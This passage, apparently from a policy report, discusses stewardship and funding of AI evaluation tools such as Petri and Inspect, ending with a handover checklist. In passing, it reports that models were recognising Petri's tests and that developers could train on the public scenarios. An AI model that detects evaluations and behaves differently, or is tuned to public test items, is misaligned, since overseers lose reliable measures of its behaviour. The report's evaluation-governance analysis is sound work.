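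Petri also needs frequent work. Anthropic released a second version after three months, partly because models were recognizing the tests. The third came out less than four months later, at the time of the handover. It separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can modify each one. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by using a real product's instructions and surrounding software.

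The transfer makes Petri more independent, but it still depends on AI developers in some ways. The main example in Meridian's guide uses two Claude models, one as the auditor and one as the judge, to test an OpenAI model. If Claude judges tend to prefer the way Claude models write, changing who maintains Petri won't correct the scores. Users can choose other models, so a researcher could have judges from two developers score the same transcripts and see whether the ranking changes. Users also need access to the models they test, and Meridian warns that developers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. Because the scenarios are public, developers can also train on them, regardless of who maintains Petri.

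Anthropic announced the transfer without mentioning any money for Petri's upkeep. If Petri needed two engineers at $250,000 each, Meridian would have to find $500,000 a year for a tool it gives away.

### Who runs Inspect now

Meridian's role in maintaining Inspect is hard to separate from that of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Patey, Allaire and colleagues (2026) list Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, under both organizations. AISI's *Inspect* website presents the framework as the institute's creation, and the framework's code is in a British government account, but Anthropic counts Inspect among Meridian's tools.

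The two organizations also work together on newer products. UK AISI worked closely with Meridian to build Inspect Scout, which helps researchers analyze the long transcripts that agents produce. NIST reports that the US center's staff contributed to Scout's design. Petri is now a joint project of Meridian and UK AISI's Red Team.

This arrangement gives Inspect some protection. If ministers closed UK AISI, Meridian's engineers could continue from a copy of the code, and if Meridian failed, the government would still have the official version. But both organizations rely heavily on Allaire. His account on PyPI, the site from which people install most Python software, lists 15 projects, including Inspect, Inspect Evals, Scout and two add-ons for Petri. Others may also be able to release these packages, since a PyPI project can have several owners, but anyone who stole the password to this one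 account might be able to tamper with much of the field's testing software.

Meridian's independence also depends on who funds it and who sits on its board. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Meridian's guide to Petri names the funders or board members, or gives a budget. These omissions aren't evidence of a problem, but if an AI developer supplied most of Meridian's money, the transfer would have achieved much less than Anthropic intended. Before contributing, a donor should ask for a list of funders like the one Epoch AI publishes, which includes every donation of $70,000 or more.

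### Choosing a steward

| Steward | Main advantage | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation or other nonprofit | Rivals can all support it without any of them owning the tool | Grants end, or the largest donor sets the priorities | Meridian Labs for Petri |
| State body | An annual budget and its own need for the tool | Budget cuts or a change of politics | UK AISI for Inspect |
| Company | Engineers who use the tool in their daily work | The company loses interest, or rivals don't trust it | Anthropic for Petri until May 2026 |
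| Volunteers | Low cost | Nobody has to fix an urgent fault | HELM since June 2026 |

A government body seems the safest maintainer of these while it needs the tool for its own work. But Founders Pledge warns that political support for UK AISI has weakened and that the institute "could be dismantled quickly". Founders Pledge has an interest in making the threat sound serious, since it is explaining its own $100,000 grant to a think tank for polling and publicity to defend Britain's work on AI safety. Even so, UK AISI had already refused to pay for the larger Inspect Evals team in 2025.

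A nonprofit steward can also close. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a research fund of more than $10 million that the Meridian Institute (unrelated to Meridian Labs) used to administer. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then took over the fund's management. The fund survived, but under the AI companies' own association instead of an outside administrator. Naming a second steward in advance would make such a transfer less likely.

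Several users could also share the cost of a nonprofit steward. If eight organizations each paid £45,000 a year, they would cover the £360,000 for Inspect Evals, and the tool would survive the loss of any one of them. Each group in the earlier calculation would save about £45,000 on checking. But as with any public good, each organization would prefer the others to pay. Contracts that promise paying members a faster response to urgent faults would give organizations a reason to join while keeping the tests free for everyone.

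### A handover checklist

The builder, the new steward and the main funder should agree on five points in writing before the builder's money runs out.

1. Who owns the code, the name, the website and any secret test data. At least two people should be able to release new versions, so that losing one person or password doesn't stop the work.
2. Who maintains the product, for how many hours a week, and who fills in when that person is away. The agreement should also set a response time, such as the three days that Inspect Evals promised.
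3. How much money the steward holds in reserve. A year of upkeep is a sensible minimum, or £360,000 for a collection like Inspect Evals in 2025. An endowment that paid this amount forever would need about £9 million if the steward spent 4 percent a year.
4. Who takes over if the steward closes, and which funders or AI developers the parties would not accept as owners.
5. When the steward may stop maintaining the product, and what it must do first.

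Builders are probably most tempted to skip the last point, because few people like to plan the end of a new product. For a collection of tests, the rule could be that the steward stops repairing a test once the best models from three developers have all scored above 95 percent on it for six months. At £4,000 per test per year, retiring 50 of 200 tests would save less than £200,000 a year, because many tests share code.

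Easy tests can still be useful for checking that a new model is set up correctly. Researchers run tests from Inspect Evals for this, because a strong model that suddenly fails an easy test may just have the wrong settings. So the steward should keep a few old tests working and archive the rest. Each archived test needs a copy of the exact software versions it last ran on, a clear warning that nobody maintains it, and a link to a newer test if there is one. If its questions were secret, the steward can publish them when it archives the test, unless they are dangerous.

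A hosted service can't be archived in this way, because its users need running computers. Users should get at least six months' notice so they can finish their experiments and download their data. The service in the earlier example costs $1.2 million a year, so those six months would cost $600,000. The operator has to set that money aside while it still has funders.
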